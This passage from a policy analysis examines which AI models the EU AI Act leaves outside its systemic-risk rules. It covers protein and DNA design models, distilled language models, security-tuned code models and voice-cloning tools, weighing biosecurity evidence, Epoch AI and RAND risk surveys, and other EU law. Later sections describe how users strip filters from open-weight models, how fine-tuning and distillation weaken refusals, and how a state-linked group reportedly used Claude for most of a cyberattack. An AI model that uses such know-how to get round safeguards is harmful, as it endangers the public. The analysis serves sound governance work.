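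4. A protein model cannot do most of what large language models do.
5. A protein model therefore lacks high-impact capabilities, and its risks are not systemic, however serious they are.

A July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter supports step 3. The statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. The experts wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

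Step 5 follows only if a regulator compares models across their whole range of capabilities. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities", and a regulator could also compare these one at a time. The large version of ESM3 probably designs proteins better than a language model can without specialised software. Its capabilities in that field would then exceed those recorded in the leading general models. If ESM3 is itself general-purpose, it may be one of the most advanced general-purpose models for protein design.

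Comparing single capabilities could also capture harmless models. For example, a general-purpose model that was the best in the world at translating Basque would have high-impact capabilities. The rest of Article 3(65) would exclude most such models, because a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, security or similar interests. But the capability route applies automatically, so the Basque model's provider would have to notice that the model qualified and then argue that it posed no systemic risk. Comparing whole models is more workable for that route and probably closer to what the legislators meant.

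The Guidelines quote Article 3(64) as referring to "the most advanced models", leaving out the words "general-purpose AI", which appear in the European Commission's own copy of the Act. The shortened wording would let a regulator compare ESM3 with specialised programs such as AlphaFold. The omission is probably just an abbreviation, since recital 111 also has the full phrase. The Guidelines could not change the definition in any case.

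### Annex XIII and biological sequences

Designation gives the Commission more room. It has to take into account seven criteria in Annex XIII, which begins, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, with the number of parameters. The criteria support designation to different degrees for the two kinds of model:

| Criterion | Large protein or DNA model | Small distilled language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Number of parameters | Weak support | Weak support |
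| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Arguable: small beside web text, but large for biology | Arguable: a good teacher can supply high-quality data |
| (c) Training compute, cost, time or energy | Weak support | Usually weak support |
| (d) Type of input and output | Strong support | Weak support |
| (e) Benchmarks, range of tasks, autonomy and tools | Mixed: strong results, but in one field | Stronger if the model works well as an agent |
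| (f) Reach among businesses | Probably weak support | Possibly strong support |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Probably weak support | Possibly strong support |

Carey (2025) observes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other or whether the Commission must apply all of them. A biological model could therefore qualify because of point (d) alone, or fail to qualify because most of the other points count against it.

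Point (d) provides the best textual argument for including biological models. It gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input and output, and refers to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". If each modality has its own state of the art, a protein model does not have to match a chatbot at law or programming. Hopkins, in Tech Policy Press, takes the mention of biological sequences as a sign that biological risk was a concern behind the Act. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could designate ESM3, based on point (d) and on published work that presents ESM3 as a state-of-the-art model for protein design.

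The annex's mention of biological sequences does not show that legislators had purely biological models in mind, because such sequences could be one of several inputs to a large language model. Recital 111 also calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors of generality", and a test of protein design alone would not be a strong predictor. The annex only lists criteria for designation, so it cannot change the definition in Article 3(64).

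But the Commission may not need to rely on that definition, because Article 51 also allows it to designate a model with an equivalent *impact*. Qureshi and colleagues write that the decision would have to rest on high-impact capabilities, which is a stricter test than the article sets. The Act does not define impact. Annex XIII mentions it only in connection with reach, and presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. A protein-design service is unlikely to have that many business customers. However, Article 3(65) treats foreseeable harm to public health as a separate source of significant impact, and it would be odd if the word had a narrower meaning in Article 51.

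The Commission could probably designate a leading biological model that counts as general-purpose if it had good evidence that the model could contribute to serious harm. Its case would be much weaker if it argued instead that the model matched the most advanced models overall. Designating the open version of ESM3 would also be difficult, because the state-of-the-art results come mainly from the large version.

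The Commission could designate a small distilled model as posing systemic risk because of its reach or a single dangerous skill. Businesses often prefer small models because they are cheap to run, so 10,000 business users is not many for a popular one. But anyone can download an open model without registering as a business, which makes users hard to count. The Joint Research Centre's collection includes a report on reach as a criterion. A skill such as finding software flaws would be a more convincing ground if the student had kept most of its teacher's ability, since the risk would then come from what the model can do.

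### How designation works

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It can also specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.4*). It could use that power to define high-impact capabilities for models of biological sequences, which would largely settle the comparison problem for designation.

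Designating models does not seem to be a priority for the Commission. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports on an internal document showing that the Commission had moved the criteria for designation down its list for 2026. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December. Mätzler describes providers that had to answer extra questions from the AI Office in August, and these providers probably entered the systemic-risk tier through the compute presumption.

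Limited staff may be part of the reason. In July 2025 the drafters of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The European Parliament and Council have since required that the AI Office receive adequate resources, without giving a number. To designate a biological model, the Commission would need scarce expertise to assess hazards in a field where evaluation methods are still immature.

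A designated provider must comply from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

This procedure could be awkward for biological models because the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve. If the Commission had designated a protein model because it led its field, the provider could point to newer models that had overtaken it, even though the old model would be just as useful as before to someone designing a toxin. A decision based on foreseeable harm to public health would be harder to challenge in this way, because the model's danger does not decrease when better ones appear.

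### The dispute over the 10^25 threshold

The drafters of the safety chapter warned in July 2025 that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Carey's figure for 2025 is about 25. In April 2026 Bertuzzi called the threshold a product of 2023 technology and said revising it would be an early test of whether the EU could keep the Act up to date without making it unpredictable for companies. The July 2026 amendment left Article 51 unchanged.

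The drafters suggested several remedies:

- a higher compute threshold
- a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption
- thresholds based on capabilities or other factors besides compute
- a statement that the Commission will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as proposed in the 2025 industry submission, would not directly affect today's biological models, because they are already below 10^25. But they would need more compute to be classified automatically. For the larger Evo 2, the requirement would rise from about 4.5 times its estimated compute to about 45 times. The hypothetical student with the 400-billion-parameter teacher would leave the systemic-risk tier, which would be sensible if the student were no more capable than other small models.

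A higher threshold would have a larger indirect effect through language models. A language model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may be well behind the leading models but still able to operate a protein-design program for a novice. Its provider currently has to assess that combination. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the provider would no longer automatically have to do so, and the protein model's provider would usually have no such duty either. The Commission could still designate the language model, but it would have to identify the danger first.

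If enforcement were limited to "the frontier", that term would also need a careful definition. If it meant only the most advanced general models, specialised models would be excluded in practice, even if they could still legally be designated. If each hazardous field had its own frontier, the limit would free ordinary large models from the duties but still cover the best biological models.

In answers that predate the Guidelines, the European Commission says it could also adjust the existing threshold and introduce additional ones. A lower threshold for general-purpose models trained on biological sequences would mean the AI Office did not have to designate them one by one. However, as Carey notes, a delegated act cannot change an essential element of a law, so a threshold set this way could apply only to models that already met the basic definition.

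### What would a biological model's provider have to do?

Signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The entry on weapons fits biological models well because it covers making attacks more destructive as well as easier to carry out. The other three entries would need only brief treatment for a model that cannot converse, write code or act by itself.

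Under the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the provider must write a framework that divides each risk into tiers, usually by capability, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. For a DNA model, one tier might begin when the model can propose working changes to a known virus, and a higher one when it can design a viable viral genome. The provider must also estimate when its future models will exceed the highest tier its existing models have reached.

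The timetable is designed for a provider that has notified the Commission of a model still in development. The provider must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release. A designated model may have been on the market for years without any notification, so neither deadline makes sense for it.

Testing would also be difficult. Many of the Code's suggested methods, such as question sets and adversarial prompting, suit a model that answers in words. A protein model cannot explain how to culture a pathogen, so a question set would make it look harmless. Its provider would need to test whether the model can predict which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, for example, or whether its designs work in a laboratory. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and making a dangerous design to test it would create the hazard the test was meant to assess.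 Stand-ins, such as viruses that infect only bacteria, would be safer but less informative.

Studies of "human uplift", which compare what people can achieve with and without a model, are also harder to run on ESM3. The participants can be novices when the model is a chatbot, but for ESM3 they would have to be trained biologists, and the study would mainly need to measure how much more dangerous their designs became with the model.

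The Code's safeguards transfer unevenly:

| Safeguard | Chatbot | Biological sequence model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove hazardous training data | Possible, but related knowledge is widespread | Works fairly well, as with viral proteins in the open version of ESM3 |
| Train the model to refuse | Standard practice | Hardly possible, because a sequence does not reveal the user's purpose |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Standard practice for online services | Possible online, but weaker for unfamiliar designs |
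| Restrict access to vetted users | Possible | Possible, and often practical because most users are professionals |

Filters usually check for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. ESM3's fluorescent protein suggests that a new design could keep a function while looking quite different from any known toxin or pathogen. The Code encourages signatories to develop methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. This is especially difficult for biological models because the knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine can also help someone evade it.

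The Code's methods suit small distilled language models much better, because these models, like their teachers, answer in words. The Code also waives its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since protecting the weaker model's weights from theft would achieve little. Many small models would qualify for this waiver.

Once a provider has published a model's weights, most of the remaining safeguards depend on other people. Users can remove a filter, retrain the model on data its developers left out, and run it where nobody can observe an incident. If the Commission designated the larger Evo 2, the Arc Institute could assess the risks and withhold future versions, but it could not retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

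## How much hazardous capability do the excluded models hold?

Only the systemic-risk tier brings safety duties, so excluding a model from Chapter V makes people less safe only if the Commission might otherwise have put the model in that tier. If a voice-cloning model entered the basic tier, its provider would have to write documentation and a copyright policy, neither of which would hinder fraud. The effect of exclusion on safety therefore depends on how much serious harm the excluded models make possible, and on whether their developers take precautions voluntarily. Researchers have studied both questions most closely in biology.

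### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI developers' industry body, draws much the same distinction as Hopkins. It separates helping more people carry out a biological attack ("lowering barriers to entry") from making an attack worse ("raising the ceiling of harm"). Language models mostly lower barriers, because they can explain a technique, suggest software and help when an experiment fails. Biological models mostly raise the ceiling, because they can propose a design that a specialist would not have found, but they offer little to someone who cannot judge the design or make it.

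The Act deals with barriers better than with the ceiling. Harvard's Belfer Center judges lower barriers to be the most immediate misuse risk, and the leading language models, which contribute most to that risk, are in the systemic-risk tier. A higher ceiling would help far fewer potential attackers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. But those people are the best placed to cause a catastrophe, and the Guidelines leave out the models that would help them most.

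### How many biological models have safeguards?

Epoch AI has listed 1,196 AI models for biology, nearly all released since September 2024. Almost half design proteins or small molecules such as drugs. About 13% modify genes or design genomes, and a similar share are in a mixed category that includes ESM3, Evo 2 and the frontier language models. Models that predict the properties of pathogens form a smaller group, but Epoch AI considers them particularly relevant to biosecurity.

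Only 3.2% of the 1,196 have any documented safeguard, which is about 38 models. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 21 of those are frontier language models and about 17 are other biological models:

| | Frontier language models | Other biological models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with any documented safeguard | 95% | 1.4% |
| Approximate number with a safeguard | 21 | 17 |
| Of these, share that filter requests or outputs | 95% | 6% |
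| Of these, share with safety training after pre-training | Not given | 65% |
| Of these, share with hazardous training data removed | Not given | 35% |

The gap is large, but the 1.4% figure somewhat overstates it. Many of these models do harmless work, such as improving an industrial enzyme, and need no safeguards. Epoch AI also used a language model to extract the information from papers, then checked by hand only the models that seemed to have safeguards. This check is better at catching models wrongly recorded as having safeguards than at finding safeguards the language model missed.

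Risk assessments before release are just as rare. Epoch AI found them for 2.5% of the models, and 60% of the assessed models were frontier language models, leaving about a dozen biological models. Evo 2 is one of the few whose developers both assessed the risks and tested for them.

It is less clear how many biological models anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes most biological tools as open-weight, but Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23%. Developers published code for running 58% of the models, which may explain part of the difference. Few developers restrict use to an online interface, where they could monitor requests.

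Compute is a poor guide to which of these models are dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that the models in its list took between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP to train, and most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. It considers data a tighter constraint on progress than compute. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already questioned compute as a measure of risk for such tools. Even if the Commission accepted proteins as a language, a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would miss nearly all the models in Epoch AI's list.

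### Which biological models cause the most concern?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a capability-based risk assessment in July 2025. According to Qureshi and colleagues, it links specific abilities of the leading biological tools to steps towards an attack. The centre then worked with the research organisation RAND on a *Global Risk Index*, which quantifies the risk.

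Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the team built the index. It found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 by targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. It judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, and picked 57 of those to cover a range of tasks and designs. It then scored each of the 57 for abilities relevant to misuse, and for how mature and available the tool was. These were the results:

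| Rating | Tools | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the tools in the red group are fully open source, which is eight tools. The team chose the 57 tools it scored because they were advanced, and did not score the other 1,074, so the index does not show that a quarter of biological AI is dangerous. Eight openly available tools is still a serious number if the ratings are right, since even one would be a concern.

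Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders cannot check the ratings, because the team did not disclose which tools it assessed. Keeping such a list secret is sensible, but it prevents lawyers from working out how many of the 13 might meet the definition in Article 3(63).

The published examples suggest that few of the hazardous tools would count as general-purpose models. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* mentions that several of the red tools can help predict mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. A tool that only makes such predictions performs one task, so even the generous reading of the definition that might include the large version of ESM3 would exclude it. The legal debate about ESM3 and Evo 2 therefore concerns only part of the hazard, and perhaps not the worst part.

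### A chain of seven steps

Qureshi and colleagues assess ESM3 with a "biorisk chain", which divides an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that access to ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. If an attacker has to succeed at every step, and success at one does not affect the others, the chance of success overall is

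P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_7

where p_1 is the chance of completing the first step, and so on. Suppose the chance at each step is 50%. The overall chance is then about 0.8%. If a tool raises four of the steps to 75%, the overall chance becomes

0.75^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 4%

Modest help at several steps has multiplied the risk by five. But suppose one of the other three steps has only a 1% chance of success, perhaps because it requires materials that are hard to obtain. The tool still multiplies the risk by five, but the risk rises only from about 0.016% to 0.08%. People who worry about biological tools tend to stress how much the tools multiply the risk, while sceptics stress the hard steps.

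The numbers in that example are invented, and nobody has good real estimates. Qureshi and colleagues rated each step "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely" based on ESM3's documentation, without any experiments, and they describe these ratings as subjective. They also concede that the chain combines the difficulties of materials, laboratory access and avoiding detection into a single step.

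Their rating for design also fits the large version of ESM3 better than the open version they assessed, which is weak at design.

### Why do some researchers doubt the danger?

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 and concluded that the language models and biological tools of that time posed no immediate risk. Studies had found that language models offered little or no advantage over ordinary internet access. Biological tools were unreliable outside simulations, and data about dangerous agents were scarce. Making a new pathogen also required a well-funded team with several kinds of expertise and extensive testing facilities, none of which software could supply.

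They found no known case of anyone using a biological tool to cause harm. That is weak reassurance, because such use could go unnoticed. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Those cases came to light because the users had asked Claude, a model that Anthropic runs and monitors. But a person who runs a downloaded protein model leaves no record with its developer.

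Peppin and colleagues considered the risk worth studying. They asked researchers to examine the whole chain, and to pay more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a class. The EU's rules do nearly the opposite, focusing on general-purpose models more than on those built for biology.

The evidence on language models has since grown stronger but remains mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It also cites a study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices acquire such weapons.

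The largest laboratory trial suggests the opposite. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn skills involved in producing a virus, using harmless substitutes. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off.

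| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The difference is not statistically significant, though participants with language models got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a small hindrance or a considerable help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

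So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also well over a year old. The trial is quite convincing evidence that physical skill was still a bottleneck, but it does not provide a good estimate of what a novice could do with a current model.

Hong and colleagues tested language models, not biological tools, so the result is no evidence that ESM3 or Evo 2 is safe. It does suggest that misusing these tools takes laboratory skill, because someone who cannot complete basic laboratory work gains nothing from a better design. This supports the view that biological tools matter mainly when experts use them.

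### AI-designed genomes

The most important change since the review by Peppin and colleagues is in what biological models can design. In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that AI tools could already help design individual molecules, including toxins, but could not modify or create pathogens. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, the Academies knew of no data sets that could be used to train models to do so.

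Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute soon achieved a limited version of this. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports the first complete viral genomes designed by generative AI. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. According to CAS, a chemical information service, the team built nearly 300 designs and 16 worked. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. Such mixtures could help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

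A whole genome is much harder to design than a protein because many genes have to work together. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* explains that interactions between genes can cause failures that do not occur with a single protein. The experiment therefore weakens the Academies' conclusion, but it does not show that AI can design a human pathogen. The team started from one of the best-studied viruses in biology, whose genome has only about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for a coronavirus. CAS expects synthesis and testing to be the main obstacle from now on because, as genomes get longer, the number of designs a team has to build grows faster than the cost of modelling.

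Nor did the work require enormous models. The team used both Evo 1 and Evo 2. Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about an eighth of the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, and less than a seven-hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

### Does leaving out pathogen data help?

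Filtering the training data limits what a model can do, as it did for the open version of ESM3 with viral proteins. Evo 2's training data also excludes certain pathogen-related sequences.

The protection is weaker once a developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI warns that further training can restore abilities the developers left out, and the Frontier Model Forum considers such abilities partly recoverable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many of these safeguards have not been tested thoroughly.

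The effects of filtering may last longer in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. A biological model may have less to relearn because it has already picked up the general rules of proteins or genomes from harmless species, though researchers have not established that this explains the difference.

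Filtering is therefore worth doing for biological models because it stops casual users. It protects least against specialists with data and computing resources, who are the greatest concern and have a better chance of reversing it.

### Code models and cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, the hazardous models are mostly the ones the law covers. The models that could most help an attacker can read unfamiliar software, plan, write code and use tools, and those abilities also make a model general-purpose. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute found that in 2025 general models began to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of human experience. Two years earlier, they could complete only apprentice-level tasks.

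Real attackers have used general models too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Defenders rely on the same kind of model. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the 2025 finalists combined general language models with conventional security software and found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted.

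Narrow code models are much less worrying. A completion model such as Mellum can suggest the next lines of a program but cannot carry out an attack. A classifier that flags suspicious code helps defenders at least as much as attackers, because defenders usually have the source code.

Language models that a company has specialised for security are a harder case. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B (2025) by training one of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 5 billion more tokens of security text. Cisco reports that on some security tests it matches a Llama model almost nine times its size. The extra training took roughly

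6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a thousandth of the amount that would make Cisco a provider under the one-third rule. Meta's original model is general-purpose but well below the systemic-risk threshold, so neither company has a legal duty to test what the specialised version adds. The present danger is small because Cisco built the specialised version for defenders and it is far weaker than the leading general models. The same rule would apply to a company with worse intentions that specialised a stronger open model.

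### Cloned voices and faked images

Speech synthesisers cause the most visible harm of the models that the definition clearly excludes. Microsoft showed in 2023 that its VALL-E model could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million dollars after a video call with faked versions of colleagues.

Developers differ in how careful they are. OpenAI held back its voice-cloning model in March 2024 because of the risk of misuse. A year later, Consumer Reports examined six commercial voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had consented. Voice-cloning developers have a better record than developers of biological models, but a much worse one than developers of frontier language models.

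Plain speech synthesisers are outside the definition, but including them would change little. The basic duties do not require consent checks, and fraud against individuals is not one of the four risks that the Code of Practice always requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess. The same is true of face-swapping models, which do one job and cause harm through many separate cases of fraud or abuse rather than a single catastrophe.

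Image generators are mostly inside the definition, but some of the worst abuse involves older models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found almost 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on a single dark-web forum in 2023. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline. The first generation of Stable Diffusion (2022), which anyone can download, took about 150,000 chip-hours to train. With the Commission's assumptions, that comes to

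(5.4 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP

It is just below the threshold, though within the 30% margin of error. Classification would make little practical difference either, because new duties for a provider cannot remove the copies people already have.

### Do small students keep a teacher's knowledge or its safeguards?

A small student model cannot store all the knowledge its teacher stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. On that estimate, a student with 3 billion parameters could store about 6 billion bits, compared with 800 billion for a teacher with 400 billion parameters. The examples that developers choose largely determine what the student retains. DeepSeek's students learned to reason about mathematics and code because most of their examples required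 it, and there is no reason to expect that they also learned much virology.

Safeguards do not transfer reliably from teacher to student, because the student learns to refuse only if its training encourages refusal. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its refusals even when the developer does not intend this. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared one of DeepSeek's students with the model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to make it, and found that the student had gained reasoning ability but was less safe.

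Students can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), a teacher with an undesirable tendency generated sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired the tendency, although the data contained no visible trace of it. This happened only when the teacher and student had started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

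Distillation can make a model safer if the developer plans for it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues trained a teacher model to suppress a skill, then trained a new network, the student, on its outputs. The student retained less of the skill than the teacher and was harder to retrain in it. A company could therefore use distillation to keep a hazardous ability out of a small model, but no rule requires this for a student outside the systemic-risk tier.

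### Where do exclusion and hazard coincide?

The kinds of model rank roughly as follows, starting with the kind where legal exclusion leaves the most serious hazard uncovered:

| Rank | Kind of model | Inside the definition? | Most serious plausible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Narrow biological design and prediction tools | No | Mass casualties, through expert users |
| 2 | Large biological sequence models | Disputed | Mass casualties, through expert users |
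| 3 | Small distilled or specialised language models | Often, but modifiers usually have no duties | Help with cyberattacks or weapons, below the level of leading models |
| 4 | Voice-cloning and face-swapping models | No | Widespread fraud and abuse |
| 5 | Image and video generators | Mostly | Widespread abuse and deception |
| 6 | Capable code models | Yes | Large cyberattacks |
| 7 | Weather and game-playing models | No | Little |

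The order of the first two is debatable. Large models such as Evo 2 can do more than narrow tools, but their developers have at least assessed the risks, and the Commission could try to bring them within the Act. Neither is true of narrow tools. Chemical design tools probably also belong near the top, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

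Voice-cloning models cause more harm today than any of the models ranked above them in the table. They rank fourth because the Act's safety duties target harm on a much larger scale, so applying those duties to them would add little protection.

The ranking may change as leading general models take over more specialised work. The AI Security Institute found that general models already outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as agents. Many chose a suitable biological tool about 80% of the time when the question described a function, but all did worse when they had to work out what a realistic research scenario required. Most could operate ESM3 and one other tool, though not consistently. The Frontier Model Forum expects that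 agents will increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of restricted tools from published research, and that non-experts may use agents to build new narrow tools.

This moves some of the hazard into models whose providers have to test for it. The closed models in Lee and colleagues' tests often declined requests that involved viral proteins, which the biological tools would have processed. But users can remove such restrictions from openly released general models, which are only four to eight months behind the leading ones, according to external data that the AI Security Institute cites.

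## What other laws cover the excluded models, and how could coverage be extended?

Other EU law applies to models outside Chapter V, but usually only when someone builds a product with the model, exports it or orders DNA. These rules cover the main harms of media models fairly well, but they will cover biological models poorly at least until the EU adopts the Biotech Act that the Commission proposed in December 2025.

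### The AI Act's rules for systems

The AI Act's rules for systems apply whatever kind of model a system contains. The strictest rules are the bans on nine practices listed by the European Commission. The July 2026 amendment added the ninth, which bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that this ban covers systems that make nude images of real people or edit the clothes out of photographs. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and Article 99 allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

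The ban applies regardless of a model's compute or generality, so an app that only undresses people in photographs is illegal even if its model is far too narrow for Chapter V. But model weights are not a system until someone adds an interface, and the Act does not regulate purely personal use of AI. Offenders who run old copies of Stable Diffusion at home therefore fall under criminal law.

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule covers commercial voice-cloning services, which makes it more useful against deception than Chapter V's documentation duties would be. It does little against a fraudster who runs a downloaded model and leaves out the mark.

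Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on a system's purpose. They could cover a weather model that serves as a safety component of an electricity grid, or a protein model inside a diagnostic device. Designing proteins or genomes is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a laboratory's design software is normally outside these rules, however dangerous its designs could be.

### Export controls

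Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues report that its list of controlled items includes some biotechnology but not the weights of biological AI models. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the regulation restricts sending biotechnology software and know-how out of the EU, even electronically. These statements can both be true because the list covers software and know-how connected with particular items, such as certain pathogens and laboratory equipment, and protein models are not usually tied to any of them.

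Article 4 of the regulation also requires a licence for an unlisted item if a national authority informs the exporter that the item may be intended for biological weapons, so the authority would have to learn of the transfer in time.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding biological foundation models to the list, but acknowledge that this would not stop malicious users inside the EU. EU export controls would also not affect the arrival of ESM3 and Evo 2 in Europe, because both models come from the United States. The regulation also exempts software and technology "in the public domain", which would probably include weights that anyone can download and share. Unless the EU changed that exemption, listing these models would burden companies that keep their weights private without restricting the open models.

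### The proposed European Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is mainly a plan to make the EU's health biotechnology industry more competitive. Its Chapter VIII concerns misuse, and most of that chapter regulates physical products. Suppliers could provide "biotechnology products of concern", which an annex would list, only to customers with a legitimate need. For each sale, a supplier would have to:

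- check the customer's identity, institution and intended use
- keep a record for three years
- refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours

Warning signs would include a home delivery address, or a personal credit card used for an institution's purchase. Universities and other non-commercial suppliers would have to make the same checks, except when supplying their own staff. Benchtop DNA synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, would need built-in screening for sequences of concern. Member States could fine companies up to 5% of worldwide turnover.

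Articles 52 and 53 would create an advisory group of up to 25 experts to monitor the abilities and risks of "AI models in biological applications". If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act posed a biological systemic risk, it would have to send a "qualified alert" to the Commission and the Member States, which would have to take "appropriate measures". If the AI Act covered the model, the group would instead inform the AI Act's scientific panel, which could alert the AI Office. It is disputed whether ESM3 is general-purpose. Its classification would determine who received the warning, but experts would examine the model either way.

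Although the proposed Act would help authorities notice a dangerous model, it would not clearly empower them to act. Chapter VIII does not directly require developers to test a model, restrict access to it or report incidents, and it does not specify what the appropriate measures are. Article 53 also cites the wrong paragraph for the alerts, one about dialogue between stakeholders.

Article 33 of the proposal would help developers build such models by supporting projects that prepare high-quality data for training AI in health biotechnology, including "large-scale and general-purpose models relevant for biological" uses. The article sets no condition about data on dangerous pathogens. Its wording slightly supports the idea that a biological model can be general-purpose, although the phrase could simply mean ordinary language models that biologists use.

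The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, EU health ministers held their first policy debate on it on 16 June and agreed their position on an accompanying directive the same day. The background note for the debate, the Council of the European Union's *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), is headed with a question about how to boost health biotechnology. Parliament's health and industry committees lead its work on the proposal. EU Reporter's *ENVI opinion signals early resistance to Biotech Act SPC extension* describes an early dispute over longer intellectual property protection for some medicines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected the Commission to propose a second Biotech Act, on industrial biotechnology, later in 2026.

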